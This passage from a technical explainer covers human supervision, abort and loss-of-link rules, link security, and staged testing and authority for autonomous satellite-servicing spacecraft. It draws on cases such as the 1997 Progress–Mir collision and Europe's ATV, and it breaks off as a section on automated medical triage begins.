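Suppose a servicer is closing on its target too fast. Its navigation software puts the estimated distance and speed into a telemetry frame, a block of data with a fixed layout, and adds the time. The radio sends the frame to a ground station, directly or through a relay satellite, and a network carries it to the control centre. An operator sees the problem in the data and orders a retreat. Software at the centre turns the order into a command frame, numbers it, adds a code that proves its origin, and sends it back to the servicer.

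The servicer's receiver checks the frame for transmission errors, then checks its code and number. The numbering follows *TC Space Data Link Protocol* (2019), a standard from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats. The receiver stores the number it expects next. If a frame goes missing, the following one has the wrong number, so the receiver rejects it and the ground has to send both again. If the ground's count and the receiver's no longer match, operators can reset the expected number with a three-byte command. Once the receiver accepts the frame, the flight software checks that the command makes sense in the current phase, and the thrusters fire.

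After operators command a servicer to back away from its target, telemetry should show that the servicer accepted the command and that the distance has started to grow. Operators need both confirmations because a valve can stay shut after the computer has accepted the command. They also need time stamps, because if telemetry stops and the screen keeps showing the last values, a servicer that is drifting towards its target looks as if it is holding still.

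### Coverage and delay

| Route | One-way signal time | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct pass over a ground station, servicer at 400 km | Under 0.01 s | At most about 10 minutes per pass, or 6 if the antenna tracks only above 10 degrees |
| Relay satellite in geosynchronous orbit | About 0.25 s | Up to the whole orbit with enough relays, if the servicer can keep its antenna pointed |
| Moon | About 1.3 s | A craft in a 100 km lunar orbit can be out of sight for 46 minutes of every 118 |
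| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | A blackout about every two years, when the Sun is in the way |

The Mars figures come from Marquez's *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*. The other figures follow from geometry and the speed of light, so they exclude equipment and network delays.

Near the Earth, gaps in coverage limit supervision more than delay does. A direct link during a pass over a ground station has almost no delay, but the last few metres of the approach can take longer than the pass. Operators should therefore use relays for the close approach, or time it so that the riskiest minutes fall inside a pass.

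### Is there time for a person to help?

Human supervision can prevent a harm only if

detection + decision + transmission + execution < time until harm

Detection time includes the time telemetry takes to reach the operator. In this example, something goes wrong when a servicer is 5 m from its target and closing at 0.05 m/s, which leaves 100 seconds before contact. The human and computer times in the table are assumed, and the thrusters can brake at 0.01 m/s², as in the earlier examples.

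| Step | Relay link | Mars, 4-minute delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare and display telemetry | 2 s | 2 s |
| Telemetry travels | 0.25 s | 240 s |
| Operator notices the problem | 20 s | 20 s |
| Operator decides | 25 s | 25 s |
| Prepare and send the command | 5 s | 5 s |
| Command travels | 0.25 s | 240 s |
| Onboard checks | 1 s | 1 s |
| Brake to a stop | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 58.5 s | 538 s |

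With the relay, the servicer stops about 2.2 m from the target after travelling 2.8 m. If the same problem starts when the gap is smaller than 2.8 m, the operator can't prevent contact. The 100-second figure also holds only at a steady speed. If a thruster sticks on and accelerates the servicer toward the target at 0.01 m/s², contact comes after 27 seconds and the same operator is far too late. A planner who runs the test only at the planned closing speed will therefore overestimate how much protection the supervision provides.

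At Mars, the first sign of trouble reaches Earth more than two minutes after the collision. People on Earth could supervise this approach only while the servicer is at least 27 m from its target at the shortest signal delay, or 147 m at the longest. They can set the conditions for the servicer to continue closer than that, but nearby astronauts or the servicer itself would have to stop it.

### Forms of override

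| Form | If the link fails | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to proceed | The servicer waits | Waiting uses up air, propellant or daylight |
| Veto | The servicer goes ahead | Silence can mean consent or a dead radio |
| Abort | The servicer has only its own checks | The command can arrive too late or in the wrong phase |
| Manual flying | Nobody is steering until onboard software takes over | The pilot may misjudge distance and speed |
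| Disabling a function | The function stays off | It may be one that the servicer needs for its own protection |

Requiring operators' permission is safest for any step that can wait, because the servicer does not take the step if the link is lost. A veto, which lets the servicer proceed unless operators stop it, suits steps where stopping is itself risky, provided that the servicer has recently confirmed the link in both directions. Disabling a function before a gap in coverage needs care. If operators switch off collision avoidance to silence a false alarm and then lose contact, the servicer continues without it.

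Manual flying demands the most of the command link and the operator, although it appears to give the fullest control. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people control a simulated space robot arm with different amounts of automated help. More automation improved performance and lowered workload while it was reliable, but had severe consequences when it failed. They recommend a medium amount, which helps in routine work and leaves the operator able to recover from a failure. The collision described next shows the danger of too little help.

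### Progress M-34 and Mir, 1997

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Russia's Mir station automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. Kurs came from Ukraine, and its supply became uncertain and expensive after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia wanted to find out whether a manual backup, TORU, could handle more of the docking. With TORU, a cosmonaut on Mir moved two hand controllers, a radio link carried the signals to the ship's thrusters, and a camera on the Progress sent back the view ahead.

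*Collision in Space*, an account from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a first test on 4 March 1997. Cosmonauts had previously taken control of the Progress within about 200 m of the station. This time Vasily Tsibliyev was to take over at 8 km, but no picture appeared on his monitor. He broke off the approach and steered the craft past the station with the help of crewmates looking out of the windows. They guessed it missed by 30 to 200 m.

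Investigators suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video. Flight controllers therefore switched the radar off for the next test, on 25 June, which also removed the distance and closing-speed readings. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, which misdates the collision to July, concludes that teams must analyse the new ways a changed system can fail.

Tsibliyev took over Progress M-34 at 6 km, when it was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5. He had last practised on a simulator four months earlier, and had rested for only two days in that time. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged braking. The ship came from above, so its camera showed Mir against moving clouds. He could judge speed only from how quickly the station's image grew. His crewmate Michael Foale later said the image "didn't change in size very fast", according to NASA.

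The operator noticed the excessive speed when the ship was about 250 m away, roughly a minute before impact, and began continuous braking while steering to one side and down. The ship hit the Spektr module and its solar panels at about 3 m/s. If the braking was constant, these rough figures imply that starting about 20 seconds sooner would have stopped the ship in time. The radio delay was negligible. Nearly all the lost time passed before the operator noticed the speed, and a working range display could have helped him notice it sooner.

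Mir's hull began to leak, and the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have to leave. Aleksandr Lazutkin had seen where the ship struck, so the crew knew which module to seal. They cut or disconnected the cables running through its hatch and closed it after about 11 minutes. The station had lost power and was spinning. Foale estimated the spin by holding up his thumb against the stars, and controllers used his estimate to fire the station's engines.

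Later simulations showed that several other manoeuvres, or no manoeuvre at all, would have avoided the collision. Some cosmonauts who tried the approach in a simulator also missed the port or hit the station, but many of those runs made the ship harder to control than it probably was. Controllers had given the pilot a fast ship, a poor picture and no range data, so the accident should not be blamed on his tiredness alone.

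### The Automated Transfer Vehicle

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship of about 20 tonnes, flew to the International Space Station five times between 2008 and 2015. ESA designed it without manual flying. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) explains that, without help from the crew, the ship had to complete its mission after one failure and pose no danger to the station after any two.

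Three identical computers flew ESA's ATV cargo ship. A separate unit, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, compared the ship's position and the computers' performance with limits stored before flight. According to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006), this unit had its own computers, software, sensors, batteries and thrusters, and shared only the propellant. If it found a dangerous fault, it isolated the main system, moved the ship away and then turned the solar panels to the Sun. Its program had 15,000 of the ship's roughly one million lines of code. Engineers kept it small so that they could test all of it, and a second company checked their work.

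On DART, one bad sensor gave false data to both the main control system and the safety system. Here the monitor was independent, so a single sensor could not affect both. But the two systems shared the same propellant, so the spacecraft could escape only if the main system had left enough.

People had both permission and veto. The control centre in Toulouse had to give a positive "go", as ESA's *ATV technology for managing malfunctions* puts it, before each new flight phase, and either the centre or the station crew could stop the docking. The astronauts watched by video from about 250 m and had to agree before Toulouse sent the ship over the last few metres. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists their four commands:

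- HOLD stopped the approach.
- RETREAT sent the ship back along it.
- ESCAPE sent the ship away from the station.
- ABORT also sent it away, but through the independent hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed.

If something failed while the ship was more than 20 m away, the crew's main job was to tell ground controllers, who had more data and still had time to use it. Within 20 m, the crew were to send the ESCAPE command themselves if the ship left its corridor. Protective covers guarded the ESCAPE and ABORT buttons, and in a training session that ESA describes, the astronaut Alexander Gerst had unscrewed both covers before he needed the buttons.

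ESA tested these commands before it relied on them. On 14 March 2008, with the first ATV more than 10,000 miles behind the station, controllers in Toulouse sent a "red button" command that shut down the normal control system and handed control to the monitor, Spaceflight Now reported. On 31 March, the ship approached to 11 m. According to The Register's *Jules Verne gets intimate with ISS* (2008), the crew then sent RETREAT, which took it back to 19 m, followed by ESCAPE. All five ATVs docked, so most of the evidence for the escape system comes from tests like these.

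ESA's accounts differ on whether crew monitoring was an extra safety layer. The 2005 article says that it was not one in the ship's design, though it might catch failures that the analysis had missed. The later page calls the astronauts an extra layer. The 2005 position is better for designers, since it lets them keep the crew's button but not use it to justify weaker automatic protection.

The ATV also needed many people. Beskow's *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle* lists 57 on-site places in the engineering support team for a rendezvous. A small salvage company may want automation because it can't afford that many people.

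### How well people watch

An operator who has seen many good approaches may look less carefully at the next one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. For four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability.

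In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote code. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks didn't reveal. People fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 usable cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

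A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is suggestive at most.

Neither study involved spacecraft or professional flight controllers, who train for this work and have written limits to check against. Still, cautious mission planners could assign one person only to watch the approach, and have the team rehearse with a hidden fault shortly before the actual approach. They shouldn't treat an operator's confidence as evidence that the approach is going well.

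Operators also need a measurement that doesn't come from the system they are checking. During the last ATV docking, in August 2014, Gerst held a plastic ruler against the video screen to check the approach speed, as ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) shows. Like Tsibliyev, he judged speed from an image, but the automatic system was flying the ship, so he only had to decide whether to stop it.

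### When an abort is dangerous

An abort command that arrives late may no longer be appropriate. By then, a panel on a tumbling target may have moved across the escape path, or the gripper may have locked, in which case the servicer should not retreat.

An operator who sees no response to an abort may also cause trouble by sending it again while the first command is still on its way. In the earlier 10 cm/s retreat, the servicer ended up 1.7 km ahead of its target after one orbit. A second identical burn immediately afterwards would double that distance to about 3.4 km, perhaps too far for its sensors to find the target again.

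To avoid both problems, the command should order a retreat and leave the servicer to choose the burn from its latest measurements. Each command also needs its own number and an expiry time. The onboard software could then apply these rules:

| State when the abort arrives | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Approaching, with an escape path open | Retreat at once |
| Approaching, with the path briefly blocked | Stop closing, then retreat when the path opens |
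| Already retreating | Acknowledge the command, but add no burn |
| Gripper locked | Refuse the burn, stop thrusting, keep hold and report |
| Command expired, still approaching | Return to the last hold point and ask for instructions |

The last rule will sometimes end a good approach. This does little harm in salvage, and an old warning may still be valid. In a rescue, if the servicer has a safe place to wait, it might hold its position and request confirmation from the operator before ending the approach.

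An abort should need only one command, because a confirmation command would delay it. A cover on the button prevents accidental presses without slowing the signal.

### When the link is lost

The servicer needs a loss-of-link rule for each phase, and a definition of "lost". The control centre can send a short signal every second, and the servicer can count the link as lost after ten missed signals. A servicer moving at 0.05 m/s travels half a metre in those ten seconds. Each signal should also identify the last telemetry frame the centre received. Otherwise, if the servicer's transmitter failed while its receiver still worked, the servicer would continue without detecting that the centre could no longer monitor it.

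This table applies to the dead satellite with nobody aboard. The waiting times are assumed.

| Phase | Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far approach | Continue to the next hold point, then wait | The path already misses the target |
| Circling the line of flight at 50 m | Hold for two orbits, then retreat | The path is passively safe, but errors build up |
| Hold point directly behind the target | Hold for ten minutes, then retreat | Drag can bring the craft together within an orbit |
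| Inside the keep-out zone | Retreat | Nobody can confirm that conditions are still good |
| Jaws already closing | Continue if all onboard checks pass | Pulling back could strike the target |
| After the lock | Hold on, stop the tumble within approved limits, then coast | Letting go could cause a collision |
| Disposal burn | Don't start; if already burning, follow the limits set beforehand | Stopping halfway could leave an uncontrolled re-entry |

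The servicer can store a timetable of planned coverage gaps and apply its lost-contact rule only when silence lasts longer than expected. Loss of contact may also result from another fault, as when the LINK spacecraft lost communication because it was spinning. The servicer's own fault checks must therefore take priority over any instruction to continue.

When the target has a crew aboard, retreating may do more harm than continuing. Planners might let the servicer act on permission it already has, or make a second attempt without approval from the ground once the crew's air falls below a set reserve. If the crew have a working short-range radio, they can decide in place of the ground whether the servicer should proceed.

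When the link returns, the servicer should report its state, then discard any expired commands and wait for new permission. Procedures like these take time to write. For every part of the ATV mission, engineers and flight controllers from several agencies agreed on who would do what and what would happen if it failed. Beskow says the result filled 14 volumes.

### Protecting the link

Someone who could send false commands to a servicer could steer it into another satellite. Authentication prevents this with a secret key that only the control centre and the servicer hold. The centre calculates a short code from the command and the key, and sends it with the command. The servicer repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. Encryption hides a command's contents but doesn't by itself prove who sent it.

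CCSDS published its Space Data Link Security protocol in 2015 to add security to its existing radio formats. The protocol puts a security header before the data and a trailer after it. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016) lists it as an international standard, confirmed in 2023. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform to reliably secure current and future space data links* warns against adding security late in a design, and says that some companies have wrongly relied on keeping their radio formats secret.

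An attacker might also record a genuine command, such as "close gripper", and resend it later with its valid authentication code. The security protocol therefore gives each message an increasing sequence number, which ESA lists as a defence against replay. The authentication code has to cover this number too, or an attacker could put a new number on an old command. The expected frame number described earlier doesn't prevent replay, because it is one byte long and repeats after 256 frames.

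One implementation of the protocol, *spacedls 0.4.0* (documented on Docs.rs), rejects any command whose sequence number is old or too far ahead. Suppose the last accepted number was 500 and the window is 20. The servicer accepts 501 to 520 and rejects 480 and 900. But if operators send 30 commands during a blackout, their next genuine command is number 531, which the servicer also rejects. The team needs a secure way to resynchronise the numbers and should practise it before the close approach.

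Authentication does not protect against jamming, in which a stronger signal drowns out the real one. Narrow-beam antennas, a second frequency and another relay all make jamming harder. In Space Policy Directive-5, issued in September 2020, the US government asked operators to guard against jamming and false signals, to protect command links with authentication or encryption, and to be able to recover control of their craft. The loss-of-link rule is the last defence. If the rule let a servicer enter the keep-out zone without a link, a jammer could prevent operators from stopping the approach. If the rule makes the servicer retreat, jamming wastes time and propellant, which is tolerable in salvage but could make a rescue fail.

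If an attacker copies a key, false commands will pass every authentication check, so operators must switch to a new key that the servicer already holds. If a memory fault destroys the servicer's copy, the servicer will reject every command, including an abort. Spare keys in separate memory protect against both problems, as long as one fault or theft can't reach them all. The run-time monitor adds some protection because it can reject a command that would cause a collision, even if its authentication code is valid.

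The crew of another company's capsule won't have the keys needed to command a rescue servicer. An unauthenticated "stop" command would let them halt it, but anyone in radio range could use the same command to block the rescue. The two operators could agree on a key before the capsule flies and store it where the crew can reach it without the main computer.

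## Testing before and during flight

The monitors, escape burns and loss-of-link rules that protect a target must work in orbit, but no laboratory can reproduce a whole capture. On Earth, gravity pulls on the robot's arm, air carries heat away from its electronics, and walls reflect light into shadows that would be black in space. Engineers therefore test a servicer in stages, starting with equations and ending with flights in which they gradually give it more authority.

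### What each stage can find

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis and formal proof | Any rule-breaking command in the cases the equations cover | Whatever the equations leave out, such as a sticking valve |
| Simulation | Rare combinations of tumble, light and faults | Effects that nobody modelled |
| Flight software on a flight-type processor | Late commands, lost messages and wrong units | Real sensors, thrusters and heat |
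| Flight hardware connected to a simulator | Wheels and valves that respond differently from their models | Free motion and contact with a target |
| Robot arms and air-bearing floors | Camera errors in harsh light, and bouncing or jamming at contact | Free motion in all directions, and long distances |
| Flight | How the whole craft behaves | Many repetitions, because each attempt uses propellant and puts a target at risk |

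A proof covers every state within its assumptions, including those no one has tested. But Hobbs and colleagues note that proofs about neural networks still work only for small problems and short periods. It is more realistic to prove the run-time monitor and its backup correct, then test the rest.

After the first stage, tests should run in a closed loop, so that each command changes what the sensors measure next. Traditional spacecraft testing often replays recorded data instead. If the software brakes half a second late during a replay, the recorded images still show the servicer stopping on time, so the test misses the collision.

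Processor tests matter most for neural controllers with a safety filter. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) raises the concern that the filter's repeated optimisation can take longer on a space processor than in tests on a fast desktop computer.

Engineers also put the Mission Robotic Vehicle's payload and the assembled spacecraft through launch-vibration, electromagnetic and thermal-vacuum tests, according to DVIDS's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit*. Passing these tests suggests that the arms will survive the trip, but it doesn't show that the software will choose the right moment to grip.

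### The October 2026 framework

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in spacecraft autonomy. Operators won't fly a new system often until they trust it, and they have little reason to trust it until it has flown. Their framework, published in October 2026, is meant to close this gap with a series of increasingly realistic tests: in simple simulation, in detailed simulation, on the flight processor, on flight hardware, on robots that imitate a spacecraft's motion, and in flight. In orbit, a "watchdog" program works alongside the run-time monitor and predicts when the neural network will perform badly.

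The team tried most of this on a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests exposed an error in the pointing calculation and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

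In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun came near. It stayed within the Sun limit throughout but stopped meeting the 30-degree limit after about 1,250 seconds. The watchdog's performance forecast had started to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. A servicer could use that warning to return to a hold point. However, this was one flight, and a slowly approaching Sun may be easier to anticipate than a valve that suddenly sticks.

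The satellite only turned, so the flight did not test an approach or a capture. The team skipped the robot stage because the network used no cameras. They had not yet injected faults into the hardware tests, and they left the full analysis of the run-time monitor for later work.

The framework calls for criteria at each stage but sets no numerical entry or exit conditions. NASA had identified a similar need after DART, when investigators recommended that the agency tell contractors clearly what entry and exit criteria it expected at design reviews. A servicing team could write conditions like these, in which all the values are assumed:

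- Before processor tests, the servicer completes 2,995 varied simulated approaches in a row without breaking a safety limit.
- Before hardware tests, the software finishes every control cycle within 80 of the available 100 milliseconds for 24 hours.
- Before robot-arm tests, the hardware gives the planned response to every single fault on the hazard list.
- Before flight, the team has explained every unexpected result and repeated the affected tests after the last software change.

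### ESA's camera and docking tests

In September 2026, ESA reported that a team had tested two camera systems for the marker-guided approach described earlier. The tests took place that summer in a laboratory at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands. Two robot arms moved along 33 m rails in a dark room, where a single lamp simulated the Sun. One arm held The Exploration Company's navigation unit and the other held a scale model of a target. Olivier Faure of The Exploration Company said the system must work both in complete darkness and when glare from the markers blinds the camera.

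A scale model lets a test room simulate longer distances. If the model is one-tenth of full size (assumed), it looks as large from 30 m as the real target would from 300 m. Sunlight is harder to reproduce. With the lamp an assumed 10 m from the front of the model, a surface 1 m farther back receives about 17 per cent less light than the front, whereas in orbit sunlight would be equally strong on both.

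The docking test used models floating on air bearings over a very flat floor. From a starting gap of 4 cm, the servicer's mechanism gripped the target's interface, pulled the two together and connected one port for refilling and another for power and data. The servicer's platform weighed about 180 kg, and the team added weights to make the mass difference between the models realistic. But the models could only slide across the floor and turn about a vertical axis, so the test could not show what happens if the target tips up and out of the mechanism.

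ESA says the two tests together re-enacted the complete process, but they used different equipment, so an alignment error from the approach could not carry into the docking. The target was also cooperative, with markers and a matching interface. The campaign is therefore useful preparation for docking with a craft equipped for it, but provides only weak evidence about gripping a defunct one.

### How many successes are enough

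If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, a team needs at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

successes without a failure, rounded up. For 95 per cent confidence, the results are:

| Claimed failure rate | Successes needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
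| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A team that allows for one failure in its test plan needs 473 runs to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, compared with 299 if it allows for none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a similarly large effect for road vehicles.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, that the runs are independent, and that they resemble real missions. If a team repeats one approach 299 times with the lamp in the same place, it learns little about other lighting. The team must also set the number of runs in advance. A system with a 1 per cent chance of failure on each run has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-run test. If the team restarts the test after every failure without fixing anything, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40 per cent.

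*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers may tune a system until it passes. The final runs should therefore use cases the developers haven't seen. The paper also cites a claim that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula requires 22, so the smaller number must depend on an extra assumption.

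Good earlier evidence can justify fewer test runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a Bayesian calculation, which combines test results with prior confidence, might reduce the number of runs needed to a practical level. It is hard to find a basis for that prior confidence when the servicer is of a new kind.

Real captures have fallen far short of these numbers. Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* starts its history of civil robotic missions with ETS-VII in 1997. ETS-VII and Orbital Express caught partners they had carried into orbit, and Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles docked with steady satellites. According to SatNews' *Astroscale Successfully Demos The ELSA-d End-Of-Life Services Spacecraft* (2021), Astroscale's ELSA-d caught its own test client with magnets that year.

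The SatNews headline *No Robot Has Captured an Uncontrolled Satellite* (2026) is hard to reconcile with Shijian-21, which towed a dead navigation satellite in 2022. Even if Shijian-21 counts, one capture is almost no statistical evidence of reliability. Suppose, generously, that all servicers together had made 20 captures with no failures. If the same system had made all 20, they would show only that its failure rate was below about 14 per cent. But the servicers used different software and caught different targets, so we cannot simply add up their successes.

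### Filling part of the gap with simulation

Fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds, should include parts that work badly as well as parts that stop. DART's specification required its software to tolerate GPS velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, according to NASA, but an error of about 0.6 m/s helped start the cycle of resets that led to the collision. Injecting errors up to the specified limit would probably have exposed the problem on the ground.

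The number of tests grows quickly when engineers test combinations of faults. With an assumed 40 possible faults and the eight mission phases used earlier, there are 320 single-fault cases and 6,240 two-fault cases. If each two-fault case takes half an hour on flight hardware, running them all takes 130 days of continuous testing. Engineers can instead run them all in a fast simulator, then repeat the most dangerous ones on hardware.

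Random simulation is inefficient at finding rare failures. Before their satellite flew, Hobbs and colleagues used combinatorial testing, which systematically tests combinations of conditions, and adaptive stress testing, which searches for conditions that make the system fail. Adaptive stress testing could, for example, adjust the target's tumble, the sensor noise and the thruster delay to make the servicer pass closer and closer to the target.

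A search finds failures but doesn't show how often they would occur, so engineers have to estimate that separately. Suppose a dangerous thruster delay happens in one approach in 100,000. Engineers could force that delay in 500 simulated approaches. If 200 end in a collision, the estimated risk from this cause is 0.4 × 1/100,000, or 4 in a million approaches. With random runs, they would need about 250,000 to expect one such collision. But the 1 in 100,000 figure has to come from tests of real thrusters, because if the delay is ten times more common, the collision risk is also ten times higher.

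Flight data can show whether the simulator is accurate enough to be used this much. In the small-satellite test, the attitude difference between simulation and flight was usually under 5 degrees and was largest while the satellite settled after a big turn. That is close enough for a 30-degree pointing limit, but on a servicer, a 5-degree error would cause a 44 cm shift in a grip point 5 m from the servicer's centre.

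The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could know exactly beforehand. This is a fair test of the equations of motion, but it is easier than predicting the motion in advance. A servicing team could add a harder test by publishing a predicted range for each measurement before a practice approach. With 20 independent measurements and 95 per cent ranges, about one measurement should fall outside its range. If five or more do, the simulator is probably wrong, since an accurate one would produce that result only about once in 400 trials.

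### A million runs of a wrong model

If a million simulated approaches produced no collisions, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in simulation was below about 3 in a million. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator omits something that would make half of all real approaches fail. That possibility alone gives each real approach a 5 per cent chance of failure. One good test of the missing effect might reduce this risk, but another million simulations would not.

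Besides assuming perfect GPS velocity, DART's simulator was missing a unit conversion in one of its models. The team discovered this mistake only after most of the hardware tests were over. Results from the corrected model led to the late gain change described earlier, which helped to introduce a fault into the flight software. NASA's investigators recommended checking simulation models as rigorously as the software they validate.

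Ground tests also missed the conditions that burned out LINK's switches. Teams can reduce this risk by having a second group build an independent simulator. Any disagreement between the two simulators would show where to test real hardware. Agreement is weaker evidence that the simulators are right, since both groups may have worked from the same wrong drawing.

### When a software change resets the count

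*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them. The DART example shows why changing even one number matters. Retraining a neural network may change its behavior in situations where engineers did not intend any change.

Some test evidence remains valid after a system change. Correcting a label on an operator's screen, for example, doesn't affect earlier vibration tests or valve measurements. But if a team changes how the servicer estimates pose, it should restart the count of successful approaches for the new version. Repeating old tests can reveal new mistakes, but passing the same 50 tests again doesn't add 50 independent successes.

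Researchers on road vehicles are trying to calculate how much earlier evidence still counts when a vehicle moves to new operating conditions. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), confidence in the safety claim was 0.844 after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised it only to about 0.899, and the gain was levelling off. The result also depended on a stated belief that the new conditions were no worse. A servicer with a long record on steady satellites would need a similar argument to apply that record to a tumbling one, and the argument would be weak.

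### Widening authority one step at a time

Operators can first test a servicer's decisions without letting it act on them. For example, the servicer calculates whether it would enter the keep-out zone, while people make the real decision and compare the two. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) recommends this kind of trial and describes two safer ways to rehearse an approach in orbit. A real servicer can manoeuvre around a simulated target, or two real craft can stay 50 km apart while their software treats the distance as 1 km. Both methods exercise the thrusters, but neither gives the cameras a realistic view of a nearby target or tests contact.

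A practice approach to the real target fills some of that gap. Northrop Grumman flew one before MEV-1's docking to check the sensors and both satellites' systems. The company had not planned to repeat this on later missions, but found it so useful that it made it routine, according to NASASpaceflight's *Mission Extension Vehicles succeed* (2021).

Orbital Express increased its spacecraft's autonomy in stages. SpaceWar's *Boeing Orbital Express Completes First Autonomous Free Flight And Capture* (2007) reports that the first fuel transfers paused 17 times for ground approval and later ones seven times, with no pauses planned for the final stage. Boeing (2007) also announced a capture with no intervention from the ground. The sensor-computer failure described earlier occurred during the next major free-flying exercise, so one success at full autonomy had been weak evidence that the next attempt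 would succeed. ASTRO later flew around NextSat and captured it without ground approvals, according to SpaceRef. *Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) lists six rendezvous exercises in all, including aborts started by ASTRO and by the ground.

Otter 24C also started with limited authority. The Vanguard USA's *NASA SSPICY mission to inspect up to four dead U.S. objects* describes a plan to come within hundreds of yards of each object without touching it and save the gripper for possible later missions. Starfish lost the craft before it could attempt the inspections.

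A statistical argument supports deploying in small steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new airliner may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while an aircraft family can make tens of millions of flights in service. Regulators can't have evidence for all of those flights at the start. They need enough to cover a small fleet's first six months, and experience from those months then supports the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for road vehicles, in which cautious predictions of failure-free operation determine how quickly the vehicles are deployed.

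If a servicer has made 20 captures without a failure and we start with no view about its failure rate, a standard estimate gives it a 95 per cent chance of succeeding next time, but only a 51 per cent chance of succeeding in all of its next 20 captures. On this evidence, a team might reasonably approve one more capture but not 20 more in advance.

### Conditions for moving up and back

The table covers the final approach to one type of satellite. All the values are assumed, and the record applies only to the same software version and the same range of tumbling and lighting conditions.

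| Authority | Conditions for reaching it |
| --- | --- |
| Human approval: the servicer proposes each step and waits | 59 independent trial decisions without an unsafe proposal, which puts the unsafe rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
| Human veto: the servicer goes ahead unless people stop it | Three approaches in a row with every proposal approved unchanged; successful practice aborts by both the servicer and the ground; a measured human response that takes less than half the time until harm |
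| Unsupervised action | Ten approaches in a row with no justified veto; 2,995 clean simulated approaches after updating the model with flight data; monitor corrections to under 1 per cent of commands; every fault-injection case passed |

Ten flights would show only a failure rate below 26 per cent, so the case for unsupervised action depends mainly on the other conditions.

In the last few metres, an operator's veto may arrive too late. A team can allow more time for it by practising the approach at a slower speed. At 1 cm/s, a servicer 5 m from its target takes 500 seconds to make contact, compared with the 58.5 seconds that operators needed in the earlier relay example. A stuck thruster could still close the gap sooner, so the automatic abort must stay on.

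Moving back should take much less evidence than moving up:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| An unexplained abort, or any unplanned contact | Return every servicer with that software to human approval |
| A change to sensing, control or fault-response software | Return to trial decisions until the team has repeated the affected tests |
| Tumble, damage or lighting outside the tested range | Require human approval for that target |
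| Five of 20 measurements outside their predicted ranges | Stop relying on the simulator and require human approval |
| Monitor corrections to over 5 per cent of commands in one minute | Go back to a hold point and wait for approval |
| Two false aborts in five approaches | Stop moving up until the team has found the cause |

False aborts belong in the table because operators may switch off a system that raises too many false alarms. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues cite research in which pilots switched off even critical alarms for this reason.

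The servicer may reduce its own authority immediately, but only people should be able to raise it. After reducing its authority, the servicer retreats or keeps its hold, depending on the phase, as it would after losing its link, and then waits for approval. In a rescue, the crew's air may run out before a team can meet the conditions for restoring that authority, so the rescue team needs to decide before launch which of these events would still end an attempt, and rehearse those cases with the people who will be on duty.

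## Verifying autonomous medical triage

When a servicer reaches a damaged capsule with injured people aboard, someone has to perform triage, which means deciding whom to treat first and whom to move first based on how urgently they need care. If nobody aboard is fit to do this and no doctor on Earth can answer in time, software may have to do it using whatever sensors still work.

### How START sorts casualties

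Many ambulance crews learn a procedure called START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in the 1980s for accidents with more casualties than medics. A responder spends less than a minute on each adult:

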